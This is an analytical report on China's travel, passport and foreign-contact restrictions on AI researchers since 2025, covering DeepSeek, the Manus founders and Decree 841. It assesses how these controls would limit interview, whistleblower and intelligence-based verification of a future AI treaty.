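# State restrictions on overseas travel and foreign contact for AI researchers

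## What the restrictions are and what outsiders learn from researchers

Governments have long limited foreign travel and contact with foreigners for scientists whose work they consider strategic, especially nuclear scientists. Since 2025 China has reportedly extended such limits to leading AI researchers, including some at private companies. The term "travel and contact controls" covers all such limits on researchers, whether imposed by a state or by an employer with the state's backing. If a state stops its AI researchers from travelling and meeting foreigners, what can other states no longer find out?

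What outsiders learn from AI researchers matters to intelligence agencies today. It would also matter to the inspectors of any future AI treaty, because several proposals for verifying one depend on researchers revealing, willingly or by accident, what their laboratories are doing.

### From advice to exit bans

The mildest control is travel advice, which officially warns against a trip but leaves the decision to the traveller. In 2025, Chinese authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States but did not forbid them to go. The Wall Street Journal reported this at the time, and Bloomberg repeated it in a May 2026 report that ThePrint published in India as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026). Advice can also come from the service that decides who crosses the border. China's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and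 Entry Administration* (2026), known as Decree 841 and in force since 15 September, instructs immigration officers to "dissuade" citizens from visiting the most dangerous countries when necessary. The dangers it lists are war, crime, disaster and disease, so the clause concerns the traveller's safety and not state secrets.

A slightly stricter rule requires researchers to report trips to an authority, though they need not wait for consent. According to the Bloomberg report in ThePrint, some AI engineers in China's private sector had been subject to this rule for some time before 2026. The state learns who is going where, and travellers know that officials may question them afterwards.

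Under prior approval, a person may not travel abroad until an authority agrees. Bloomberg reported that Chinese agencies have imposed this rule on startup founders, researchers and executives at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and that they choose people by their assessed importance to the country as well as by rank or employer. This evidence is weaker than a published decree because Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and the industry ministry did not respond to its questions. The number of people covered is unknown.

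Under passport custody, an employer or agency holds a person's passport, so each trip needs its consent. State-owned enterprises in China commonly do this with senior executives. Custody is harder to defy than a prior-approval rule, because a researcher who ignores an approval rule still has a passport to show at the border.

An exit ban is an order, enforced at the border, that forbids a named person to leave the country. Chinese authorities reportedly imposed exit bans on two co-founders of Manus while investigating the AI firm's sale to Meta. Manus had moved from China to Singapore before agreeing to the takeover. Decree 841 allows ministries to impose an exit ban on a citizen who breaches export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. If national security is at stake, the authority does not have to tell the person, who may learn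 of the ban only when trying to leave.

This order, from advice to ban, ranks the controls by formal force, but their effects can overlap. An unanswered application for approval keeps a researcher at home as surely as an exit ban does, and an approval rule can cover a long list of people, while a ban covers one. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999), which interprets the freedom-of-movement article in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, therefore covers more than formal bans. It counts unreasonable delays and demands for an employer's supporting statement among the obstacles to leaving a country, and it treats access to a passport as part of the right to leave. It also says a state may not keep people in merely because they hold "State secrets", which is the most obvious justification for restricting scientists. Any restriction must be based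 on law and be necessary and proportionate in the individual case.

Two further measures can accompany any of these controls or apply where travel is unrestricted. A foreign-contact rule requires researchers to avoid, report or get permission for dealings with foreigners. It applies at home as much as abroad, and covers contact such as meeting a visiting professor, exchanging emails or taking a call from a recruiter. Concealment of identity means the state or the employer hides who does the work, for instance by leaving names off papers and staff lists or giving people a cover job.

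### Four things outsiders may want to know

Outsiders want to know at least four separate things about the researchers: who they are, where they are, what they are working on, and whether anyone can question them freely. The restrictions may hide some of these without hiding the others.

It is feasible to identify the researchers because there are not many of them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter for the most advanced AI. The estimate depends heavily on who is counted, and including every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company raises it to tens of millions. Developers have also published many of the names. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted 287 contributors in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the one on Meta's Llama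 3 and 1,254 in the one on Google's Gemini.

Researchers' whereabouts matter because people working on a project have to gather somewhere. If a dozen specialists in one technique leave their universities and turn up in the same provincial town, an analyst has a reason to look at that town. The specialists may have joined a covert AI project, meaning AI development that a state hides from other states or from treaty inspectors, but they may just as easily have joined a new company that pays well.

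AI researchers' work is harder to observe from a distance than weapons work was. Scher points out that data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with much of a physical footprint. Early research needs few chips. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett, which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had required less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips supply. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers need them to learn whether an idea that works on a small model also works on a big one. But a satellite photograph of a large data centre does not show which idea its owners are testing, whereas someone who works there could explain it.

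Even when outsiders can meet a researcher, they can't question them freely if a minder is in the room or the researcher expects to be punished for a wrong answer.

Suppose that Chen Yu, an invented researcher, develops training methods at a company in Hangzhou, publishes under her own name and speaks at a conference abroad every December. One year the authorities start requiring prior approval for her trips and then refuse it. Foreigners still know who she is, and her papers still come out. They know better than before where she is, because she cannot leave China. But they have lost the dinner after the talk, where a colleague could ask why her team had dropped a promising line of work and she could answer out of her employer's hearing.

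Under a different restriction, Chen Yu may travel as she likes, but her company has stopped publishing and a foreign-contact rule forbids her to discuss her work. She gives a general talk in December and chats about everything else. Outsiders can learn who she is and where she is, but questioning her reveals nothing about her work unless she is willing to break the rule.

Or suppose that the company removes her name from its papers and website, moves her to an office that belongs to an unremarkable software firm, and leaves her passport alone. She takes her holidays in Thailand, where anyone could talk to her, but no foreign agency has a reason to try. The state has hidden more this way than it did by refusing her trip, without restricting her travel.

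### What an AI treaty could ask of people

People-based verification means checking compliance with a treaty through interviews, whistleblowers and human intelligence, which is information a state obtains from people rather than from satellites, intercepted signals or documents. Nuclear inspectors already use some of these methods. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that agreements called Additional Protocols give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wide authority to interview people in a state's nuclear programme. No AI treaty with inspectors exists, and everything Baker and colleagues describe is a proposed design for one that states might someday sign.

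Their study, a working paper whose lead author is at the research institute RAND, draws on published literature and 18 expert interviews. Baker and colleagues imagine a Verifier, who checks compliance, and a Prover, the state or company that has to demonstrate it. The rules apply to large-scale AI work, which they define as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. They propose six layers of checks, each meant to be able to catch a violation on its own. Three monitor the hardware through security features inside the chips, taps on the data that passes between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three rely on personnel, through interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the monitoring hardware. The personnel layers need little new technology, so states could start them at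 short notice, and they take advantage of the difficulty large groups have in keeping a secret.

In interviews, employees may reveal a violation without meaning to. Colleagues can agree on a false story, but each must then tell it convincingly. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree in advance which questions the Verifier may ask. Reliable lie detection would make interviews much more effective, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing it because of its potential for abuse. Scher includes research on it among 28 candidate mechanisms, but concedes that scientists have not established the polygraph as a reliable screening tool.

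The design for this layer pessimistically assumes that a whistleblower, who discloses a violation on purpose, may live under video surveillance and use a computer that the state has compromised. Encrypted messages would not help, because the state could read them on the employee's screen. The Prover would therefore have to regularly send relevant employees on short visits to a building that the Verifier has secured, perhaps near their own office. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so its length would not reveal who had reported a violation. Inside, a representative of each side would supervise without being able to see the screen. Employees could read their employer's declarations about their own projects, and might notice that one is false even if they had never heard of a violation.

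The Prover could send impostors or leave the best-informed people at home. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier check visitors against their publication records and social media, and test whether they know what someone in their job should know. This safeguard works only if the researchers already have a public record, and concealing their identities removes it.

In national intelligence activities, spy agencies use their ordinary methods to look for signs of a violation. They may recruit human sources, intercept communications or break into computers. Baker and colleagues assign this task to states because states have experience with it; the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on those with strong ones. If a treaty included both the United States and China, a third country might trust each to watch the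 other.

These mechanisms need very different amounts of cooperation from the inspected state. Interviews require the state to make employees available and let them speak. A foreign government could run a whistleblower programme without the state's consent by advertising an address and a reward, but the programme would lose the regular visits that protect it against surveillance. Intelligence work may succeed without any cooperation.

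Each of them nevertheless depends on some contact between insiders and outsiders. An interviewer has to meet the employee, a whistleblower needs a channel that the state does not control, and a human source must come to an agency's notice and then find a way to pass on information. Intercepted signals and computer break-ins are the exception, since an agency can read a researcher's messages without communicating with the researcher. Baker and colleagues count interception and break-ins in their personnel layers, but the narrower term "people-based verification" excludes them because travel and contact controls do little to obstruct them directly.

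The office visits would take place close to the employees' own workplace, so a state could refuse every foreign trip and still allow them, whereas a strictly applied foreign-contact rule would end them. Travel controls remove the conferences and sabbaticals where an agency might meet a future source. They also make asylum less useful as a reward. Baker and colleagues suggest asylum for whistleblowers, and Scher suggests it for their families as well, but it is worth little to a person who cannot leave or whose children cannot. China's approval requirement now covers some spouses and children too, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Money can still be sent to people who cannot travel, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*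 (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, concedes that governments may see such payments as bribing their citizens to defect.

Even with full access, the personnel layers might miss a careful violator. Baker and colleagues rate their effectiveness as unclear, because a state could confine the secret to a small group of loyal, well-vetted people and keep them under watch. Automation makes that easier, because a project with fewer human researchers has fewer people who could talk. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty enters into force. A large project would still need a data centre, and builders, maintenance crews, chip suppliers and accountants would know something about an undeclared one. By contrast, Bloomberg's sources described China's approval rule as applying to founders, researchers and executives.

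## DeepSeek and the 2025 advice not to visit the United States

Two news reports from early 2025 are the main public evidence for China's first travel and contact controls on private AI companies. On 28 February the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised people at many companies to avoid the United States. About two weeks later Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu of The Information, an American technology news site, reported in *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* (2025) that DeepSeek's executives had stopped some of its research staff from travelling abroad freely. Both reports relied on anonymous sources. Later accounts often described the official advice and the company's restriction as a single government travel ban.

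### Advice from officials

*China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), a summary of the Journal's report for the news agency Reuters, gave two reasons for the advice. The authorities feared that AI experts abroad would disclose confidential information about China's progress, and that a foreign government would detain an executive, whom Washington could then use as a bargaining chip in talks with Beijing. The precedent was Canada's 2018 arrest of Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the telecommunications company Huawei, at the request of the United States.

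Some accounts add a third fear, that American companies would acquire valuable Chinese technology. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* (2025) lists it with the other two, and The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* (2026) repeats it. Neither Timsina nor The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* (2025), a South Korean summary of the same Journal report, mentions it. Chinese officials may well have worried about acquisitions, as their later investigation of the Manus sale suggests, but the evidence that they gave this as a reason in early 2025 is weaker than for the other two fears.

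The advice fits a fear of arrest better than a fear of leaks. Timsina reports that officials discouraged executives in AI and other sensitive industries, such as robotics, from visiting the United States and its allies unless absolutely necessary. Neither summary mentions advice against going anywhere else. To prevent arrests, officials need only keep prominent executives out of the United States and countries that might detain someone on its behalf. If they were trying to prevent leaks, they would have to worry about every destination, and about junior engineers with detailed knowledge as much as about founders.

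The fear of leaks is clearer in what the authorities required of executives who travelled anyway. They had to report their plans before leaving and, once home, tell officials what they had done and whom they had met. The second requirement is a foreign-contact rule. For example, a founder who had dinner in San Francisco with a former classmate now at OpenAI would have to report the dinner or risk a colleague on the same trip mentioning it. The debriefings could also help Chinese intelligence by showing which foreigners were asking questions and what they were asking about.

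The Asia Business Daily places the directives in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang, the eastern province where Alibaba and DeepSeek have their headquarters. Nover (2025), writing for the news site GZERO, also attributes the warnings to officials in those three places. None of these accounts names an agency. Local officials may have been passing on a central government instruction or acting on their own. China's State Council Information Office did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the Journal's report.

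The Journal gave two examples of trips that founders did not make. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The Asia Business Daily presents this as a result of the advice, but Timsina gives no reason for it, and Liang could have had other reasons, since DeepSeek had become world-famous a few weeks earlier. The second case is stronger evidence of official intervention, because the founder of another major Chinese AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing. Officials had therefore intervened in at least one founder's travel before DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 and before President Xi Jinping met leading technology executives that February. In Nover's account, Xi used that meeting to urge on them a "sense of national duty".

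Some Chinese companies still recruited in the United States. Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou had stands at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, in San Diego in December 2025 to recruit Chinese graduates of American universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. But recruiters may know little about their employer's most advanced work, and some may already live in America, so their presence is weak evidence of whether leading researchers followed the advice.

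### Passport custody at DeepSeek

Liang founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang, in 2023. Its parent company is High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had set up earlier. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a step-by-step reasoning model that rivalled the best American systems at a much lower reported cost. That March, The Decoder put DeepSeek's staff at about 130 and High-Flyer's at about 200.

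Three people familiar with the company told Osawa and Liu that executives had "in recent weeks" barred some of the employees who developed AI models from traveling abroad freely. High-Flyer enforced this by holding passports, according to Firstpost's *Why DeepSeek has banned its employees from leaving China* (2025), which cites the same report. The aim was to protect "confidential information that could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets", according to The Information, as quoted in The Verge Today's *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports*.

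Two other people said that, in a separate measure, the Zhejiang provincial government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person. The Information had reported in February that DeepSeek was considering outside money for the first time, which gave investors a reason to ask for meetings. Someone about to put a large sum into an AI company will ask about its chips, its costs and its next model, and a founder who wants the money has an incentive to answer. A foreign agency on good terms with the investor might learn a good deal without any researcher leaving Hangzhou.

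Who decided to take the passports is still in dispute. Osawa and Liu report that the company's executives forbade the travel. The parent company kept the passports. DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to act on its own, because it had few staff and its rivals now wanted to hire them. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, says one aim of the tighter rules was to stop key employees from leaving the company, although it attributes those rules to the government.

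The evidence for state involvement is circumstantial. Officials in Zhejiang were already deciding which investors could meet DeepSeek's leaders and had been advising against trips to the United States. Holding employees' passports was an established practice at state-owned enterprises. The mention of state secrets also suggests a concern beyond the company's own profits. The Decoder said at the time that nobody had confirmed whether the restriction came from management or the government, and no later account has established which. DeepSeek and High-Flyer carried out the restriction, but officials may have ordered it, hinted that they wanted it, or only welcomed it.

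Whether the company acted alone or on state orders would matter to anyone trying to get the restriction lifted, because a company under orders would need the state's agreement to return the passports. It makes no practical difference to an engineer without a passport, or to a foreigner hoping to meet that engineer.

The number of people affected is just as uncertain. Osawa and Liu wrote of "some" employees in research and development. The Decoder's article from that March says that employees working on AI models had to surrender their passports, which sounds like all of them, but a later Decoder article refers to "a few prominent" employees. In a company of 130 people, that could mean anything from a handful to most of the staff. If High-Flyer held the passports of five senior researchers, foreigners could still meet dozens of their colleagues at conferences abroad, but if it held everyone's,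 foreigners could meet DeepSeek staff only in China.

None of these accounts says when, or whether, High-Flyer gave the passports back.

### How later accounts changed the story

Within days of the second report, other outlets attributed a larger role to the government. On 17 March, Firstpost described the Journal's travel advice as an "order prohibiting" AI experts from visiting the United States, though the same article later says the government had "advised" them to stay away. ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees* says High-Flyer was "compelled" to store the passports. The headline of the Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* refers to China taking strong measures against DeepSeek, but the text says High-Flyer confiscated the passports.

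The claim about investor screening also became stronger as other outlets repeated it. Osawa and Liu described a province checking people before meetings, but NDTV wrote that the Chinese government directly helps decide who may invest. NDTV and Firstpost also wrote that Xi's administration had labelled DeepSeek a "national treasure", whereas Osawa and Liu wrote that DeepSeek's fame had earned it "a status akin to national treasure". Neither outlet cites a new source for its version.

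In an article about the 2026 restrictions, Noqta claims that Zhejiang's authorities told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek. If true, this would suggest that the province worried about Chinese competitors as well as foreign ones. The March 2025 accounts in The Decoder, Firstpost and NDTV do not mention such an instruction.

Several accounts also get the date wrong. AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent* (2026) says that High-Flyer began holding passports around December 2025 and attributes that date to Bloomberg. The Next Web, writing in May 2026, says that the controls began at DeepSeek "earlier this year". Both dates are too late, because DigiBanglaTech's *China's Tightened Tactics on AI* (2025) relayed the passport story on 15 March 2025, two days before Firstpost did. Osawa and Liu placed the restriction "in recent weeks", so it probably began in February or early March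 2025.

The December date may come from a different event. The Cryptonomist (2026) credits Bloomberg with a December 2025 report on travel restrictions for some DeepSeek executives, and does not mention passports. AI Tool Briefing may have combined that report with the older one about High-Flyer. If The Cryptonomist is right, some restriction was in force at DeepSeek nine months after the first report, but it could have been a new one for executives rather than a continuation of the one for research staff. The 2026 date is simpler to explain, because InternetUA relays a Bloomberg statement that the authorities have restricted travel by AI specialists at private companies since the beginning of 2026. That statement concerns the later requirement for official approval.

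The Next Web also confuses the two measures. It says Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that researchers at more companies must surrender their passports to their employers. The text of that report in ThePrint describes approval by the authorities before each trip, and the only employers it mentions holding passports are state-owned enterprises. The evidence that private AI companies other than DeepSeek hold passports is therefore much weaker than The Next Web's article implies.

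### Published models and unavailable researchers

DeepSeek restricted its researchers but published much of their work. It releases the weights of its models, which are the numbers a model acquires in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. It also publishes technical reports on how it built the models, from which an American expert could explain them to legislators without having met anyone from the company. In testimony for the science committee of the US House of Representatives, Stoyanovich used these reports to explain that DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion of them for each token, or piece of text, which saves computing power. Stoyanovich also described a training method that reduces the need for people to label examples by hand.

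The Decoder saw a sharp contrast between the travel restrictions and DeepSeek's reputation for openness. The two can be reconciled, because the company can cut sensitive material from a paper before publication, while an engineer answering a question has to decide on the spot how much to say. A competitor who heard about a failed method that the paper left out could save months of work. The engineer probably also knows about the next model, which may be a year from release.

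Published figures can also leave out what a foreign government most wants to know. DeepSeek's researchers put the cost of V3 at under $6 million, a small fraction of what large American companies spend, according to Firstpost. Someone who had worked on V3 could say how much the earlier experiments and failed attempts cost, and might know how many advanced chips DeepSeek owned, which is sensitive information for a company subject to American export controls. Examining the model's weights would not confirm the number of chips, and Firstpost could cite only a BBC report that Liang was said to have gathered 50,000 of Nvidia's A100s, which the United States has since barred from export to China.

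The openness was also DeepSeek's choice, and the company could end it with its next model. Outsiders would then have more need to talk to DeepSeek's researchers, but High-Flyer might still be holding the researchers' passports.

So far that has not happened. DeepSeek has continued to publish and to name its authors. The Hoover Institution (2026) counted 356 of them across seven papers, the latest from April 2026. In 2025, foreign observers lost the chance to meet some of these people outside China. Foreigners could still go to Hangzhou, but an engineer who talked to them there would have more reason to fear surveillance than at a conference in Vancouver or Paris. Investors could still meet Liang, but only after provincial officials had screened them.

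People close to the company kept talking to reporters. Five of them described the new restrictions to Osawa and Liu within weeks of their introduction. In April 2026, four people told The Information that Tencent and Alibaba were in talks to invest in DeepSeek. That July, the company told prospective investors orally that it was suspending a later funding round. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter. These leaks all concerned travel rules or money. They did not reveal which training methods DeepSeek was trying or what its next model could do, which an intelligence agency would also want to know.

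## Approval requirements and exit bans in China in 2026

The controls of 2025 relied on official advice and on one employer holding its employees' passports. In 2026 Chinese government agencies themselves began deciding who in the private AI industry could go abroad. In March they barred two co-founders of Manus from leaving the country. They also told selected people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before traveling abroad, under a rule that no agency is known to have published. On 31 July the State Council issued Decree 841, which gives ministries a new ground for imposing exit bans.

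The decree's text does not support some news reports' claim that it is the law behind the approval rule. The difference matters to the people affected because someone whom a ministry bars from leaving normally has a right to written reasons, while an engineer whose request for approval goes unanswered may have no right to reasons or any other response.

### The Manus founders

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Meta agreed to buy the company for about $2 billion in 2025, after it moved from China to Singapore. In March 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, summoned co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign direct investment rules, then told them they could not leave China. The Financial Times reported this, citing three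 people with knowledge of the matter, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

Xiao and Ji were based in Singapore, so the Chinese exit ban could restrict them only because they had come to Beijing. Staying away would also have been risky, since Chinese authorities were scrutinising the sale of their company. Other founders who have moved abroad now have a reason to hesitate before answering such a summons or going home to visit family.

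In April the authorities ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, says that China blocked the acquisition, which suggests the deal was still pending, but Bloomberg described a demand to unwind it. In September, 黃 (2026) reported in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流*, an article for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, that Meta had begun to separate the two companies' operations and data systems. The order applied to the transaction and did not restrict anyone's movements. It may also have come too late to recover everything, because Meta's engineers will remember whatever Manus's staff had explained to them even if Meta returns the files.

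Neither Bloomberg Law nor the Associated Press names a legal basis for the exit ban. The State Council issued Decree 841 four months after the ban, so a more likely basis is an older clause in the Exit and Entry Administration Law, which lets State Council departments stop citizens from leaving if they may endanger national security or interests. Chinese law also bars criminal suspects from leaving, but the reported questions were about investment rules, not a crime. It is unclear from the September reports on travel restrictions whether Xiao and Ji may now leave.

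The ban kept two experienced founders in China, along with whatever they work on next. It could not have concealed much, because both were publicly known, their product was on the market, and a buyer examines a company before paying $2 billion for it.

### Approval lists at private companies

Bloomberg reported the prior-approval rule on 26 May. According to the version in ThePrint, China had for years restricted the travel of prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, but extending such limits to private companies was unusual.

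Officials choose people partly by their individual importance, so outsiders can't tell who is on the list from an organisation chart. A 26-year-old engineer who has worked out how to stop a large training run from failing could be on it while the finance director is not. Researchers can't be sure of their own position until an official tells them, whereas under a rule based on rank, the chair of a state-owned company knows on appointment that the company will hold their passport.

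Bloomberg's sources spoke only of "relevant authorities", so it is unclear which agency receives a travel application, how long it takes to answer and whether it explains a refusal. Nobody has reported how often officials refuse, and the refusal rate matters most for what foreigners can still learn. If officials approve nearly every trip, they gain a record of who went where and a chance to warn travellers before they leave, but conferences carry on much as before. If they refuse most trips to the United States and Europe, foreign researchers lose contact with the people who know most.

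On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the rule had been extended to the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies, whose work the state considers critical to national security. These relatives now need approval even for a short trip. According to InternetUA, two sources said that agencies had already told several specialists to get approval for their relatives' travel, and that Beijing planned to add more people over time. The September report also mentioned chip companies, whereas the May report had concerned AI specialists.

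Accounts differ on how many families this covers. Herald Business' *기술유출 막겠다고 이 정도까지?* (2026), a South Korean article, describes an extension to the immediate families of everyone already subject to approval. 黃 reports that the measure is not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether the same rule applies to the relatives of all restricted staff. 黃's account matches Bloomberg's wording, quoted by InternetUA, which refers to "certain" company leaders.

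The newest account, 吳 (2026), is a Newtalk article from 1 October titled *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*. It adds that the rule covers relatives' family visits and short business trips as well as holidays. 吳 also notes that China's older restrictions on scientists and state executives sometimes extended to their families, so what is new is applying this practice to private technology companies.

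吳 writes that the official aim of including relatives is to stop technology from leaking abroad through key staff or people close to them, but that outside observers suspect the real aim is to prevent whole families from fleeing. The second explanation fits the inclusion of children better, since a schoolchild is unlikely to know anything about model training, but a researcher whose children are in China has a strong reason to return from a trip abroad. It also suggests that officials do approve some researchers' trips, because they would have less need to restrict families if the researchers could never leave.

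All these accounts of the approval rule go back to Bloomberg and its anonymous sources, so the Korean, Taiwanese and Ukrainian articles do not confirm one another. Reuters repeated the May story the same day in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026), but said it could not immediately verify it. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment. The rule probably exists, because Bloomberg's sources described it twice, four months apart, with consistent details, and it resembles what China already does with nuclear scientists.

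Some later articles describe stricter controls than Bloomberg, which reported that senior AI engineers must ask permission before travelling abroad. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), which reproduces a report from the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail, says that Beijing has reportedly prevented senior AI engineers from travelling abroad.

### What Decree 841 allows

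Decree 841 is a public document. Most of its 19 articles are unrelated to AI and cover safety warnings for tourists, false statements in visa applications, and agencies that help people obtain travel documents. The provision most relevant to researchers is one sentence in Article 4, the last of three grounds on which authorities may bar a Chinese citizen from leaving the country.

| What the citizen has done | Who may impose the ban | How long it lasts |
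|---|---|---|
| Obtained travel documents by fraud or crossed the border illegally, and served administrative detention for it | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
| Broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the person's provincial government after an embassy or another body has verified the facts | Six months to three years from the return to China |
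| Violated export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another relevant State Council department | No limit stated |

A technology ban requires a violation; being important, being well informed or wanting to work abroad is not enough. But Article 4 leaves the list of rules open by adding "or other regulations" after export control and technology trade. It also doesn't require that a court or regulator has already punished the person, so the ministry that imposes the ban can decide for itself whether a violation took place. A ban for document fraud, by contrast, can only follow a completed penalty. The Globe and Mail refers to people "suspected" of violations, which is looser than the text, although the difference between suspicion and a finding by the ministry may matter little in practice to a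 researcher stopped at the airport.

An AI researcher might commit such a violation without carrying any files. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, advise technology companies to ask whether cloud storage, remote access, portable devices or even oral communications could amount to a cross-border transfer of controlled technology. If Chen Yu, the invented researcher from Hangzhou, explained her training method to a foreign colleague over dinner, and the method were on China's export-control list, the conversation might count as an unlicensed export. A ministry could then bar her from leaving China again. The clause also covers more conduct each time the government adds a technology to its control lists.

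Companies are likely to respond before any ministry does. Song and Guan recommend that employers sort staff into categories, check travellers before departure in proportion to the risk, keep written records and tell travellers exactly what they may discuss. They list AI among the fields whose research staff need particular attention. A company that follows this advice will in effect have its own rule on foreign contact, which could silence many people whom no ministry would have barred.

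The words "may endanger" set a low standard. A ministry has to show only that a violation could harm China's industrial or technological security, not that it did, and Article 4 defines neither term. The Associated Press left out "may" and reported that a citizen could face a ban if the action endangers security, which makes the test sound stricter than it is. The phrase still excludes some violations, such as an exporter's mistake on a customs form for an ordinary product, which would be hard to describe as a possible threat to Chinese technology.

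Only central government departments can impose an exit ban under the technology clause, though a provincial government can bar someone from leaving for endangering national security while abroad. The Zhejiang officials who reportedly screened DeepSeek's investors would therefore have to persuade a ministry in Beijing to use the technology clause against a DeepSeek engineer. Article 4 names only the commerce ministry, but its wording allows for others, such as the industry ministry.

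The clause's harshest feature is its lack of a time limit. Song and Guan observe that it prescribes no uniform fixed term, which would allow a ministry to set a short ban in one case and leave another open-ended. Open-ended bans on AI researchers are hard to justify on the decree's own terms. Methods that give a laboratory an advantage one year are often common knowledge a few years later, so the danger from letting someone travel should shrink with time. Yet nothing in Article 4 requires a ministry to review an old ban. By comparison, a person who committed a crime against national security abroad can expect to travel after three years at most.

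Article 6 requires the authority that bars someone to tell that person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the decision, and how to challenge it. Song and Guan read this as a duty to give notice before the ban takes effect, but the article does not say when notice must be given. It requires the authority to notify immigration officers promptly, and sets no deadline for notifying the person.

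The exception to this duty is wide because it covers criminal investigations and "similar matters" as well as national security. Border officers who stop the person pass on only what the authority's notice to them contains, so the person may not learn the reasons and would then have difficulty contesting them.

It is unclear how often ministries will use the exception in technology cases. A ministry could argue that any threat to key technology is a threat to national security. But Article 4 of the decree distinguishes national security from technological security, and Article 6 mentions only national security, so a lawyer could argue that a technology ban normally requires written reasons. The reports from September and October do not name any AI researcher who has received such a ban, so as far as the public can tell, this argument is untested.

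### What the approval lists could rest on

Song and Guan conclude from Article 4 that the authorities may not stop a person from leaving China solely because of their occupation or employer. They also say the decree creates no new system of exit approval. They write for corporate clients and their opinion does not bind any ministry, but the text supports both points. By contrast, officials put people on the approval lists that Bloomberg described because they are important, without any reported violation, and require them to apply before each trip.

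吳 nevertheless treats the decree as the legal source for the tighter restrictions that followed it. But the approval rule was already in use by May, and the decree took effect in mid-September. The restrictions were extended to families after that, but Article 4 concerns a citizen's own violations and provides no ground for restricting a spouse who has committed none. The lists must have some other basis or no formal basis.

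One possible legal basis for stopping AI researchers from leaving is Article 12 of the National People's Congress' *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), in force since July 2013. It lists the citizens who may not leave, including criminal suspects and people whom a court has barred because of an unfinished civil case. Its fifth item covers anyone who may endanger national security and interests, if a relevant department of the State Council has decided to stop them. The person need not have broken any law. An official could reason that an engineer who knows the design of an unreleased model might endanger national interests simply by meeting the wrong people. Song and Guan cite the same item as the existing legal basis for exit restrictions.

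Article 12 also allows other laws and regulations to add grounds for exit bans, and the State Council has now done so. Another Han Kun memo, *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示* (Chen, Duan and Xie, 2026), describes the decree's exit bans as additions to those in Article 12. If so, the technology clause does not limit the older power, and a ministry that cannot prove an export violation can still use the fifth item of Article 12.

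Article 12 allows bans on particular people but does not create a standing duty to ask permission to travel. An agency could create such a duty in practice by telling researchers to apply before each trip and reserving formal bans for those who do not. Applying the article to families would be hard to justify, because a department would have to decide that, for example, a spouse's week-long trip to Thailand might endanger national interests.

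The State Secrets Law requires people whose posts involve state secrets, known as secret-related personnel, to obtain approval before going abroad. It forbids approval if the authorities think the trip would endanger national security or cause major damage to national interests. Restrictions continue for a period after the person leaves the post. These rules are very close in form to what Bloomberg described. A report in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026), uses the same term in its headline, which mentions the families of "secret-related personnel".

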